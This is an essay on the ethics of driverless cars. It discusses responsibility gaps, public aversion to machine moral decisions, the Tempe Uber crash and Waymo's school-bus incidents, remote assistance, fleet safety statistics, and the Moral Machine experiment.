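The three philosophers don't think their case against weapons fails if it also counts against driverless cars, but the two differ in several ways. A weapon is meant to kill its target, whereas a car that kills somebody has failed. Pedestrians are safer when cars make fewer mistakes, but an enemy soldier gains nothing from a more accurate weapon aimed at him. The objection also concerns decisions about life and death, while a car spends nearly all its time on everyday risk choices.

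In a crash dilemma, the difference is much smaller. A car that steers at an adult on the pavement to save a child has selected a person to hit, and he could complain that whatever selected him could not value his life. So the objection applies to driverless cars, but only to a small part of what they do. Suppose they would cut road deaths in a city from 100 a year to 60, and that one of the 60 would result from such a choice. The objection applies to that one death, and banning the cars because of it would mean 40 more deaths a year.

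Purves and colleagues could accept this. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply to them, overstates their conclusion as saying that deploying such weapons is impermissible even if the weapons decide as well as humans. They say the reason against deployment is always there but that other considerations can outweigh it, for example if machines made far fewer moral or practical mistakes than soldiers. Fewer factual and practical mistakes is the benefit they expect from driverless cars.

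Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why being killed by an autonomous weapon should be significantly worse than being killed by a human soldier. It seems even harder to explain why a pedestrian's death should be worse when a self-driving car causes it, because human drivers hardly ever kill pedestrians as the result of a considered decision.

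### A decision that belongs to somebody

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that a moral decision belongs to the particular person who has to make it. In his main example, Adam's father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, his father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam gives the details to an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps soundly.

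Sparrow thinks Adam is a fool for using an app to decide whether to let his father die. Nobody would say that of Brian, who uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, because anyone could do that sum for him. But if Adam comes to think he was wrong to let his father die, he will feel remorse for his own decision, and he can't pass that remorse to the app.

Sparrow's argument against moral machines follows from this. A moral decision is always a decision for someone, who has to live with having made it. A machine has no life that guilt could ruin or forgiveness could change, so no decision can be a moral decision for it. Sparrow adds that a machine lacks moral authority. People give weight to moral advice partly because of the life of the person offering it, which is why a sentiment that is banal on a tea towel can be profound from someone who has lived by it. He also thinks that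 people could be justified in attributing remorse to a machine only if it had a face and body expressive enough for them to tell real remorse from pretence.

Passing a cyclist seems closer to Brian's problem than to Adam's. Any competent and considerate person could decide how much room to leave, and the cyclist loses nothing if someone other than the driver decides. But if the driver clips him, she is the one who will feel remorse. Sparrow can accept both points, since he says that anyone could in theory make a practical decision while moral responsibility for it remains personal. On this view, people may let a car decide how to pass the cyclist, but they are responsible for letting it decide.

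Sparrow's conclusion is therefore less hostile to driverless cars than his title suggests. He accepts that engineers can build machines that have better or worse effects and show people more or less respect, but he insists that human beings do all the ethics, whether as designers or perhaps as users. If a machine will face moral questions that these people can't anticipate, he sees a strong reason not to use it, but only if the stakes are high enough.

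His claim about faces is harder to accept. At most it shows when people would have grounds to attribute remorse, and a being might feel remorse without giving anyone such grounds. The Gradient suggests that useful robots will need something like guilt in order to correct their errors. Software updates can already do part of what guilt does. Engineers can change the software in a fleet of driverless cars after a bad crash and, if the fix works, no car will repeat the mistake. A remorseful driver may promise not to repeat a mistake and then do so anyway. But engineers don't acknowledge to the injured person that anybody wronged her just by updating the software.

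### Moral machines, or only good conduct

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, argue that there are strong reasons to go on developing artificial moral agents responsibly. They use a four-level scale from the philosopher James Moor:

| Level | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its behaviour can have ethically significant effects | A kettle that can burn your hand |
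| Implicit ethical agent | Engineers have made it behave acceptably, without any representation of ethical principles | A cash machine that pays out the correct amount |
| Explicit ethical agent | It represents ethical principles and applies them to new situations | A car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the fewest, in order to maximise happiness |
| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, intentions and free will | An adult human being |

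Formosa and Ryan mostly defend explicit agents and leave aside whether anyone could build a full agent. They admit their pedestrian-counting car is simplistic, but think engineers could probably build a basic version now. By this standard, the Munich planner with its five principles is also an explicit agent in one narrow field, while a car that just keeps a fixed distance from cyclists is an implicit one.

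A higher level doesn't guarantee better treatment, though. The pedestrian-counting car would steer at one person to spare two, a policy the German commission would not endorse, while the car that keeps a fixed distance might never hurt a cyclist. Sparrow would say that the explicit agent only shallowly imitates ethics. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that people should avoid building it.

The abstract of *Incorporating ethics into artificial intelligence* in The Living Library also starts from the premise that cars lack moral agency. It concludes that familiar kinds of human ethical choices can deal with much of the problem, so there is little need to teach machines ethics. This works well for a speed limit outside a school. But a car on the open road still needs some way to compare a cyclist's risk with a passenger's time, and it hardly matters whether programming it to do so is called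 "teaching ethics".

If a vehicle's conduct is known, it is very plausible that only conduct matters on the road. Traffic standards exist to protect people, and a cyclist with a metre and a half of space is equally protected whoever or whatever left it. But nobody can observe everything a car will ever do, and correct behaviour in one case may not carry over to another. A driver who understands why she keeps clear of cyclists will probably keep clear of a man on stilts too, while a car that has only handled cyclists correctly may not. A moral agent at the wheel would therefore be useful as a sign of how the vehicle will behave in untested cases, even if it has no value beyond that.

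### Who answers for the harm

When a human driver carelessly runs someone over, there is a person to blame. In a driverless car, the people on board are more like bus passengers. The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases where a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held to account. The argument that such gaps exist is roughly that it is fair to blame people only for what they could foresee or control, and a machine that learns may do things nobody could foresee or control. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine itself, so nobody is to blame for some of the harm it does.

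A gap in responsibility is easy to confuse with two other situations. If the Waymo in Santa Monica was driving at a reasonable speed, the girl's injuries were an accident, and a careful human driver wouldn't have been to blame either. In the Cruise case, many people contributed to the dragging, including whoever decided that a car could move off so soon after a collision. The blame may be hard to divide among them, but that doesn't mean there is none. A real gap would require a careful company that tested its software widely and a car that still cut across a cyclist in a way that would be plainly reckless in a human driver.

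A company that puts thousands of cars on the road can still foresee that some will fail badly, though not which ones or how, and it can be held responsible for accepting that risk. Sparrow now similarly holds that designers or users become responsible for whatever a machine does in situations they could not anticipate. This is surprising because he argued in a well-known 2007 paper that if an autonomous weapon killed a civilian by mistake, nobody could legitimately be held responsible, including the programmers and the commander.

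Part of the gap may remain after this answer, because being responsible for taking a risk isn't the same as being responsible for cutting across a cyclist. If the company took every reasonable precaution and its cars are much safer than human drivers, accepting the risk may not have been wrong. The cyclist's injury is then nobody's fault, though it would have been somebody's if a human had been driving. That may feel unfair to him, but having fewer injuries is surely better, even if nobody is to blame for those that still happen.

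The legal gap is easier to close, because a legislature can decide who pays without finding anyone at fault. It could make the manufacturer pay for every injury its cars cause by driving badly. This would give the company that controls the software a reason to improve it, though the cost could also delay cars that would have saved lives. If the owner had to pay instead, the victim could easily identify who was liable, but a private owner can do little about the software beyond keeping it updated. For a taxi fleet, the owner and the developer may be the same company, in which case the legislature doesn't have to choose between them.

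With compulsory insurance, victims would not have to prove which part of the software failed. The insurer could pay first and recover the money from the manufacturer later. A shared fund, paid for by a levy on every driverless car, could also cover crashes whose cause nobody can establish or in which the car's manufacturer has gone bankrupt. But careful and careless companies would pay the same unless the levy reflected their safety records.

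Any of these schemes can close the gap in legal responsibility, but not the gap in moral responsibility. Sparrow uses strict liability, which makes someone pay regardless of fault, as an example of how the two can differ. An injured cyclist who is paid from a fund still doesn't know whether anyone did wrong. He may also want an explanation, an apology and some assurance that it won't happen again, which a company can give but a fund can't. Some people would rather keep a human in control so that there is always someone to blame, but blaming that person is fair only if they had a real chance to prevent the harm.

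Purves and colleagues mention the opposite possibility, a "merit gap", in which a machine does something admirable and nobody deserves the praise. If a driverless car saves a child with a brilliant swerve, her parents may not know whom to thank. This seems much less troubling, and Purves and colleagues wonder whether people treat praise and blame differently or are inconsistent about what they attribute to machines.

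### How people judge machines that decide

Many people dislike machines making moral decisions. Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), report nine studies of this dislike, the first of which was about driving. They recruited 242 people online in the United States and Canada and told them that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, and half read that an autonomous computer program would. Participants then rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5.

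The human driver scored 4.33 on average and the program 2.80, a very large difference of 1.6 standard deviations. (The paper gives 23 exclusions, but its statistical test implies that about 240 people were included. The difference in scores is too large for this to matter much.) The program's score is just below the middle of the scale, so people were closer to doubtful than to horrified. Nobody told them how well either one drove, and they were used to human drivers.

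Bigman and Gray then studied other fields, including parole, where a supercomputer making the decisions scored 1.80 and a committee scored 3.42. People rated the computer as less able to think than the committee and far less able to feel, and a statistical analysis suggested that both perceptions partly explained the aversion to the computer.

People may object to machines making moral decisions because they expect machines to decide worse, so Bigman and Gray also held the decision and its outcome constant. In one study, either a doctor or a computer chose a risky operation for an injured child, and the child died. Participants rated the computer's authority to decide at 1.91 and the doctor's at 2.81. The description had called the computer "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which probably lowered its score, although the researchers later ran a similar study about a drone strike without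 that wording. In medical and military cases, the aversion persisted even when the decision turned out well, but the researchers didn't test this for driving.

In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) at Osnabrück University asked which action was more acceptable once a car was in a crash dilemma. In their first study, 184 people wore virtual-reality headsets and, as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, watched a car veer one way and then the other. Some saw a human driver, while others saw a car with no steering wheel, labelled as self-driving. Whether a human or a computer was driving made no significant difference to their choices.

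A second study, with 368 people and simple online animations, found small differences in how people judged self-driving cars and human drivers. The car could stay on course and endanger between one and four pedestrians, or swerve and endanger one person. When swerving endangered the car's occupant, support for a self-driving car swerving rose significantly once there were two pedestrians ahead instead of one, whichever viewpoint participants had. For a human driver, observers' support rose significantly only at four. Kallioinen and colleagues conclude that people judge the two largely alike but more strongly prefer that self-driving cars minimise harm. The evidence for that stronger preference is tentative because it comes from complicated statistical interactions in one of the two studies.

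These results don't contradict the American ones, because someone can think that a car and a driver should do the same thing in a crash and still want the driver to decide.

Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, asked people in China about both. Participants read that an autonomous system drove as well as an experienced driver called Mr Y, which removes one reason to prefer him. In the first experiment, 254 people considered a car that had to hit either one pedestrian or two. In the second, 269 people considered a car that had to either hit two pedestrians or go over a cliff, killing the driver. Each participant read about either Mr Y or the system making one of the two choices.

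People preferred Mr Y in both experiments. They also attributed more moral agency to him, meaning roughly the capacity to understand right and wrong and act accordingly. On a five-point scale, he scored 3.37 to the system's 3.01 in the first experiment and 3.52 to 3.06 in the second. These gaps are fairly modest, and the second is partly due to a difference in the story. When each drove off the cliff to save two strangers, Mr Y scored 4.34 and the system 3.30, but Mr Y gave up his own life while the system gave up someone else's, so people weren't rating the same act.

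The most interesting result is what happened after participants learned the outcome. Before that, in the cliff experiment, they rated Mr Y's authority to decide at 4.00 and the system's at 2.27. Among those who then saw the car stay on the road and hit the two pedestrians, the rating for Mr Y fell from 4.03 to 2.92 and the rating for the system rose from 2.24 to 2.77. Much of the initial preference for a human seems to have been trust that he would do the right thing, and it nearly vanished when he saved himself. (The participants were about 25 on average, and Dong and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to less collectivist cultures.)

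### Whether aversion is evidence of a wrong

Purves and colleagues think there are good arguments behind the widespread aversion to autonomous weapons. In the parole study, people objected to the computer partly because it lacks a mind, which is a reason a philosopher might also give. This explains why people object but doesn't show that they are right to. Bigman and Gray themselves compare the aversion to others, such as the aversion to vaccines, that affect behaviour and policy even if they are misplaced.

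The aversion is evidence of a wrong only if it responds to something that matters morally, and not just to unfamiliarity or doubts about competence. The studies suggest it responds to a mixture of these. Bigman and Gray reduced the aversion by making the machine's greater expertise especially obvious, so some of it is probably about competence. Making the machine seem more capable of feeling didn't reduce it, which counts somewhat against the idea that people mainly want a decision-maker who can feel.

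People also care what ethics the machine follows. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (2025), Myers and Everett used four studies with 2,604 participants to examine how people see AI systems that give moral advice. In the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, they say that trust depends on the system's accuracy and on whether people are comfortable with its moral reasoning. Distrust of utilitarian advisers seems at odds with the views of the Osnabrück participants, who if anything wanted self-driving cars to be more utilitarian than drivers. People may want different things from an adviser and a car.

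Aversion could help to make something wrong even if it began as a mere feeling. Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* defends the intuition that there is something ethically problematic about weapons that choose their own targets, and he has argued that using them would show disrespect to the many people who find them revolting. Pedestrians can't opt out of meeting driverless cars, so a similar argument gives cities a reason to consult them before letting the cars in. But pedestrians' aversion is a weak reason to keep out cars that would save their lives, especially if it fades once they have seen how the cars drive.

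People's aversion to machines making moral decisions matters a great deal in practice, because a safer car saves nobody if people refuse to ride in it or have it on their streets. Bigman and Gray found that people object less when the machine only advises and a human makes the final decision. That arrangement might suit a hospital or a parole board, but a person who had to approve braking for a child would respond too late.

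## Where a human can stay in the loop, and what it costs

People who want to keep human judgement in driving usually have in mind a driver who can take over, an assistant at a screen, or engineers and regulators who set the standards and review the results, not someone who must approve each use of the brakes. These roles allow different amounts of time and different views of the street, which greatly affects whether intuition can work in them.

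### A driver on standby

In a Level 3 car, the driver can watch a film until the system alerts her to take over. Takeover time is the delay between that alert and her taking control. A systematic review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), puts the average at 2.72 seconds, though the averages of individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The dataset behind *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) contains 519 such averages and 18 factors that influence them, including the driver's age, what else she was doing, the type of alert and the urgency of the situation.

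At 50 km/h a car covers nearly 14 metres a second. Without slowing, it travels about 38 metres in 2.72 seconds, 69 metres in five seconds and 275 metres in 19.79 seconds. If a child steps out 15 metres ahead on a dry road, the car can just about stop in time by braking hard at once. If it had to wait for its driver to brake, it would reach the child in just over a second, long before the average driver had control.

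Real takeover times may be better or worse than these figures suggest, because many studies use simulators, and the review notes that times in real cars can differ substantially. Takeover time is also an incomplete measure, because the quality of a takeover also depends on the driver's mental load and understanding of the situation, according to research cited in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026). A driver can grab the wheel within two seconds and still not have noticed that the woman by the kerb is walking backwards to film her toddler.

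Missing cues matters even more for moral intuition than for steering. Kahneman and Klein hold that skilled intuition is recognition, which depends on cues. If they are right, a driver who has just looked up from a film can at best make a snap choice, because she hasn't seen the cues.

A standby driver can do better when the car warns her early. If it alerts her 300 metres before a funeral procession, she has more than 20 seconds at 50 km/h to decide what to do. But a car that can detect the problem that far ahead can also slow down and stop, and then anyone could make the decision, including someone in an office. Unlike the person in the office, she can hear the street, look wherever she likes and wind down the window to ask a mourner.

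### The death in Tempe

Some supervisors have a harder job than the Level 3 driver, because they get no request to take over and have to notice that something is wrong. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The official investigation report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers both the software and the operator Uber employed to supervise it from the driver's seat.

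WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the software could not determine whether Herzberg was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and that its designers had not accounted for people who cross outside crosswalks. The software identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely and avoid her.

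The supervisor was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, when it was some 17 metres away, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, when it was about 35 centimetres away. The NTSB said the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

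An attentive person might well have prevented this death or made the collision less severe. That required no moral subtlety, since anyone who saw a woman in the road would know to brake, but the supervisor wasn't paying attention. The job was to watch a car that drives acceptably nearly all the time and to be ready for the second in which it doesn't. After hundreds of uneventful miles, a supervisor has evidence that watching is pointless, and that evidence gets stronger as the software improves. A standby human is therefore likely to add less safety as the machine gets better, which is a problem for any plan to keep one as a permanent safeguard.

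A standby driver seems to close the responsibility gap. In Tempe, it was fair to put some of the blame on the supervisor, since she could have put her phone away. The people who relied on one person's attention to protect the public from software with no provision for jaywalkers also had a chance to prevent the death, and they had months to think about it.

### An assistant at a screen

A remote assistant has more time than a standby driver if the car has stopped to wait for her. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The assistants don't watch the traffic. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a request, an assistant answers, and the software decides whether to use the answer.

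The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published letters in which developers describe what their assistants do. Waymo's assistants do anything from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, but they cannot steer or drive the car. They answer within seconds on average, and the car resolves most of its questions before anybody replies. Waymo says these requests are not designed to help with real-time collision avoidance. Nuro also keeps its assistants from driving and designs its software to override any input that could create a risk. By contrast, Tesla's staff can, as a last resort, take direct control of a car that has stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph.

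Waymo's assistants are advisers who are often not in the loop at all, because the car can usually proceed without them and can reject their advice. The software determines when to consult them and what to ask. In these fleets, a human can look at a scene only after the software has flagged it as needing one.

The working conditions don't favour intuition either. Waymo measures its assistants' performance by correctness and handling time. This suits a queue of short questions, but an assistant who keeps looking at a scene because it feels wrong will have a worse handling time.

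Some of what assistants know does reach the cars. Motional, which also develops driverless cars, says in its letter that path plans reviewed by its staff can become training data, so that the cars need less help over time. An assistant's judgement can then affect the whole fleet even after her shift ends, although the software learns from the path she approved and may not learn what she noticed.

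Waymo wrote in its letter that an alert about a collision should reach an assistant in about a tenth of a second, but that the car is designed to pull over "with or without this confirmation". After the Cruise dragging, Koopman argued that a car should instead stay where it is and briefly wait for a person. Waymo's cars may be more cautious in practice than the letter implies. In Santa Monica, according to the NTSB, the car first stopped in its lane.

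In the letters in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, all seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants help, so outsiders cannot tell whether human judgement is a routine or rare part of these journeys. The senator's staff also worry about transmission delays, which averaged between 100 and at least 300 milliseconds one way. Such delays would matter a lot for remote driving, but another third of a second matters much less when an assistant needs several seconds to read and answer a question. The staff have better reason to doubt every company's claim that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, because a car in Austin, Texas, had followed such advice.

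### The school buses in Austin

Waymo's cars had been driving past stopped school buses in Austin since the autumn of 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause. Waymo had designed its software to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended. The software then sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the way while the bus still had its stop arm out.

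A car shouldn't obstruct a bus, and it should stay put while children may be crossing. Both duties are sensible, but the software wrongly ranked the first above the second. This apparently did no harm until a change in prediction, which nobody would have thought of as an ethical change, brought the two duties into conflict. Waymo responded by removing that ranking.

The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, and all 3,067 affected cars had new software by 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

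NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a mistake made by a human remote assistant on 12 January 2026. Just before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past while students were boarding.

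The human drivers on that street did no better. Four other vehicles passed the bus while the Waymo waited, and the driver behind the Waymo followed it past the bus.

A remote human will rarely face an easier decision than this one. The car was stationary, the question was factual and had a yes-or-no answer, and a mistaken "yes" would have meant only a short wait. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The senator's staff ask whether the assistant held a US driving licence, but Waymo's overseas assistants work in the Philippines and this one was in Michigan, so the lack of a licence probably wasn't the problem. Whatever caused the error, the car relied too heavily on the answer, given that it had enough evidence of a school bus to stop and ask. Engineers could require a second opinion before a car acts on the riskier of two answers.

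It isn't clear how well the software fix worked either. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The NTSB is also investigating another pass on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. NHTSA has not yet established the causes, so nobody can yet tell how many of the later incidents came from software and how many from assistants. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

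Waymo also claims to be better than human drivers around school buses. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company's chief safety officer says that human drivers in Austin used to pass school buses illegally more than 10,000 times a year, while Waymo's cars did so at least two dozen times. The claim may be true, but these totals can't establish it because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos. A fair comparison would require knowing how often each encountered a stopped bus.

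The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were being picked up and dropped off. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked the company on NHTSA's behalf whether it would comply, and a district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo had refused. The district knew the streets and the children, and had time to think before making its request. If people want human judgement to matter in driverless traffic, giving bodies like school districts some power over where and when the cars run might do more than putting another assistant at a screen.

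### Control without a hand on the wheel

The district wanted a kind of control that doesn't involve driving. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a theory of such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They think a person's presence at the controls is the wrong test, because she may be there and control nothing that matters, so they set two conditions instead.

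The first condition, called tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. In the Austin case, the car should wait when the bus's signals are on and drive on when they are off, because the signals indicate whether children may be crossing. The second condition, called tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and recognises that others can rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

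The car in the Tempe crash met these conditions poorly even though it had a human at the wheel, and an empty car could meet both better. The software didn't respond to an obvious reason to stop, a person in the road. The supervisor was the natural person to hold responsible, but she may not have known how badly the software handled people away from crosswalks.

Waymo's school-bus software failed the tracking condition for eight weeks. It did better on the tracing condition, since engineers found the fault and the company decided how to respond. But the recall report attributes those decisions to a Field Safety Committee and a Safety Board. Committees can divide understanding and responsibility until no individual has enough of both, and outsiders can't easily tell whether this has happened.

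Whether meaningful human control keeps intuition in the loop depends on which human reasons the car must respond to. If they are only the reasons its designers had in mind, a car can be under control and still crush a cat while a woman crouches beside it, because nobody had thought of that scene. This reading preserves responsibility and people's considered judgements, but not anyone's intuition about the scene. The relevant reasons could also include those the designers would recognise immediately if they were there, which is closer to what most people want from control. But the car would then have to respond to everything a thoughtful person would notice, and no test before release can establish that it will. In practice, companies can test for the reasons they have thought of, and they discover the others once the cars are on the road.

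Intuition is more likely to work after the event. Someone who watches a video of a Waymo passing a school bus that is loading children feels at once that it is wrong. She can then find out what happened, check whether she still thinks so on reflection, and ask for a change that will reach every car in the fleet. Most drivers never review their own driving so carefully. But people can only review incidents that were recorded or reported. School buses in Austin carry cameras that film anyone who ignores the stop arm, while most cyclists have no camera. Incidents involving school buses may also go unreported. When NHTSA opened its first investigation after a single reported incident, it judged it highly likely that there had been earlier ones.

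### How safe the fleets are

Having people make the decisions in the moment again would also lead to more injuries, and Waymo's crash record gives some idea of how many. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

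| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected from human drivers over the same distance. For crashes that injured a cyclist, the numbers were 9 and 65. Across all types of injury crash, Waymo's cars were in 841 fewer than expected, from which Waymo infers that at least 841 people avoided being hurt.

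Waymo produced these figures itself from crash reports that it has to file with NHTSA. It publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation, and has had its methods peer reviewed. The comparison still depends on some assumptions. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, but that result rests on about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

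The human average includes drivers who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo concedes that it can't produce a local crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A careful driver presumably crashes much less often than average, but even one with half the average rate would be in nearly three times as many injury crashes per mile as a Waymo. The figures also leave out freeways, and none of the five cities gets much snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

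Waymo's record also measures the safety of its cars and remote assistants together, not of the software alone. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that what matters is whether this combination is acceptably safe. The record therefore can't show what would happen without the assistants, or with a standby driver in every car.

Other developers have published much less. In a letter to Senator Markey, Nuro claims more than 1.7 million autonomous miles with no "at-fault" incidents. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, ordinary drivers would be in about six injury crashes over that distance, many of them somebody else's fault, so Nuro's claim is encouraging but weak evidence.

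If Waymo's benchmark is right, a law requiring humans to drive those 271 million miles would have led to roughly 840 more crashes in which someone was hurt. Anybody who defends human intuition at the wheel has to explain what benefit would have justified those injuries. Saving a few cats and preventing some illegal passing of buses would not be enough, particularly as human drivers also pass buses illegally.

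### Whether people should still drive

Sparrow and Howard (2017) take this reasoning to its end in *When Human Beings Are Like Drunk Robots*. Sparrow is the philosopher who denies that machines can be moral, but he doesn't think a car has to be moral to replace a driver. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to expose other people to much more danger than necessary when a safer way to travel is available.
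2. Once driverless cars are safer for third parties than human drivers are, anyone who drives exposes other people to more danger than necessary.
3. So it will then be wrong to drive, and driving should be illegal.

If a robot drove like a drunk, a regulator would take it off the road. Sparrow and Howard think human drivers will be the moral equivalent of that robot once machines drive sufficiently better than people. They apply the same standard to machines, and hold that it is unethical to sell driverless cars before they are safer than human drivers.

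The argument doesn't yet apply to most roads. It is quite strong in the five cities that Waymo measured, but even there a ban on human driving would require enough driverless cars to carry everyone who now drives.

One reply is that a ban would take away an important freedom. If the freedom is only the pleasure of driving, Sparrow and Howard have a good answer, because nobody may drive drunk however much they enjoy it. But driving also lets people travel without depending on a company. When Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways in November 2026, its customers could still drive there themselves. After a ban, a decision by one regulator or one operator could strand a whole city. That is a reason to have several operators and good public transport before any ban, and perhaps never to ban driving completely.

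A less drastic option is to let a person drive a car that can overrule her. German law already requires driverless cars to refuse a supervisor's proposal if it would endanger someone. A car with that power over its driver could make the judgements she has no time for, such as braking for the child, and leave her the others, such as whether to wait behind the cyclist. This would not match a driverless fleet unless the car could also stop her from speeding past a school, and each additional power leaves her with less to decide.

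Another objection is that people would lose the skill of driving. This counts against relying on standby drivers, since someone who hardly ever drives should not take over in an emergency. The objection is stronger when applied to the other people in the system. The engineers who decide how fast a car may pass a school, and the assistants who respond to its requests for help, draw on years of driving experience. Waymo requires its assistants to hold a driving licence. Thirty years after a ban, few of the people setting the standards would ever have slowed down because they saw a child's shoes behind a van. They would have far better data than today's engineers, but they might be worse at noticing what is missing from it.

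Another reply is that you can't tell from an average who bears the remaining risk. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 60 people in cars and 40 on foot each year, and driverless cars would injure 10 in cars and 45 on foot. Total injuries would fall from 100 to 55, but pedestrians would be worse off and would have grounds to complain despite the lower total. Sparrow and Howard partly meet this objection by counting only the danger to third parties, but that danger could also fall overall while rising for some of them.

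Waymo's results don't follow that pattern, because injury crashes fell by more for pedestrians than for road users as a whole. The improvement also varied by crash type. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. Seven pedestrian crashes are too few to divide by age, disability or neighbourhood, so even a large overall improvement doesn't rule out a new danger to a small group.

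Children who ride school buses in Austin may be such a group. According to the NTSB, another Waymo passed a bus on a special-needs route two days after the assistant's mistake. No car hit a child either time, so neither event appears in the injury figures.

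## How far people disagree, and about what

Suppose three people watch a driverless car wait behind a cyclist for half a minute. Two are utilitarians. One approves because she thinks the delay mattered little to the passenger, but the other gives more weight to people's time and thinks the car should have overtaken. The third, a virtue ethicist, approves because squeezing past would have been inconsiderate. The utilitarians disagree about what the car should have done despite sharing a theory, and the virtue ethicist agrees with one of them for a different reason.

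People can disagree about which moral theory is right, about the verdict in a particular case, or about how much weight a factor deserves, and they can disagree about one of these without disagreeing about the others. A dispute about theory or weights matters on the road only if it changes what the car does. For example, raising the penalty for delay behind the cyclist from just under 4 to just over 4 changes the verdict. Surveys of moral opinion mostly record verdicts, but people often read them as evidence about theories or weights.

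### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of verdicts comes from the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw a driverless car about to crash that could either stay on course or swerve. One group of one to five characters would die and another would live, and the visitor clicked the outcome they preferred.

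Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the program drew the other 12 from about 26 million possibilities. Two of these 12 dilemmas tested each of six factors: the characters' sex, age, fitness, social status, species and number. The program also varied three other factors, making nine in all: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

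A single decision is weak evidence of a person's reasons, because several factors change at once. The researchers therefore used all the decisions to calculate how much more often people spared characters with a given feature than characters without it. The difference in probability between young and elderly characters was 0.49, which means people chose the young about three times out of four, since the car always spared one group or the other. The preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were also very strong. People moderately favoured pedestrians who were crossing legally, and they had weaker preferences for pedestrians over passengers, for women and for fit people.

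Nearly 493,000 users also answered questions about themselves. Splitting them by age, education, sex, income, politics or religion never reversed a preference. Both men and women, for example, tended to spare women, though the tendency was stronger among women.

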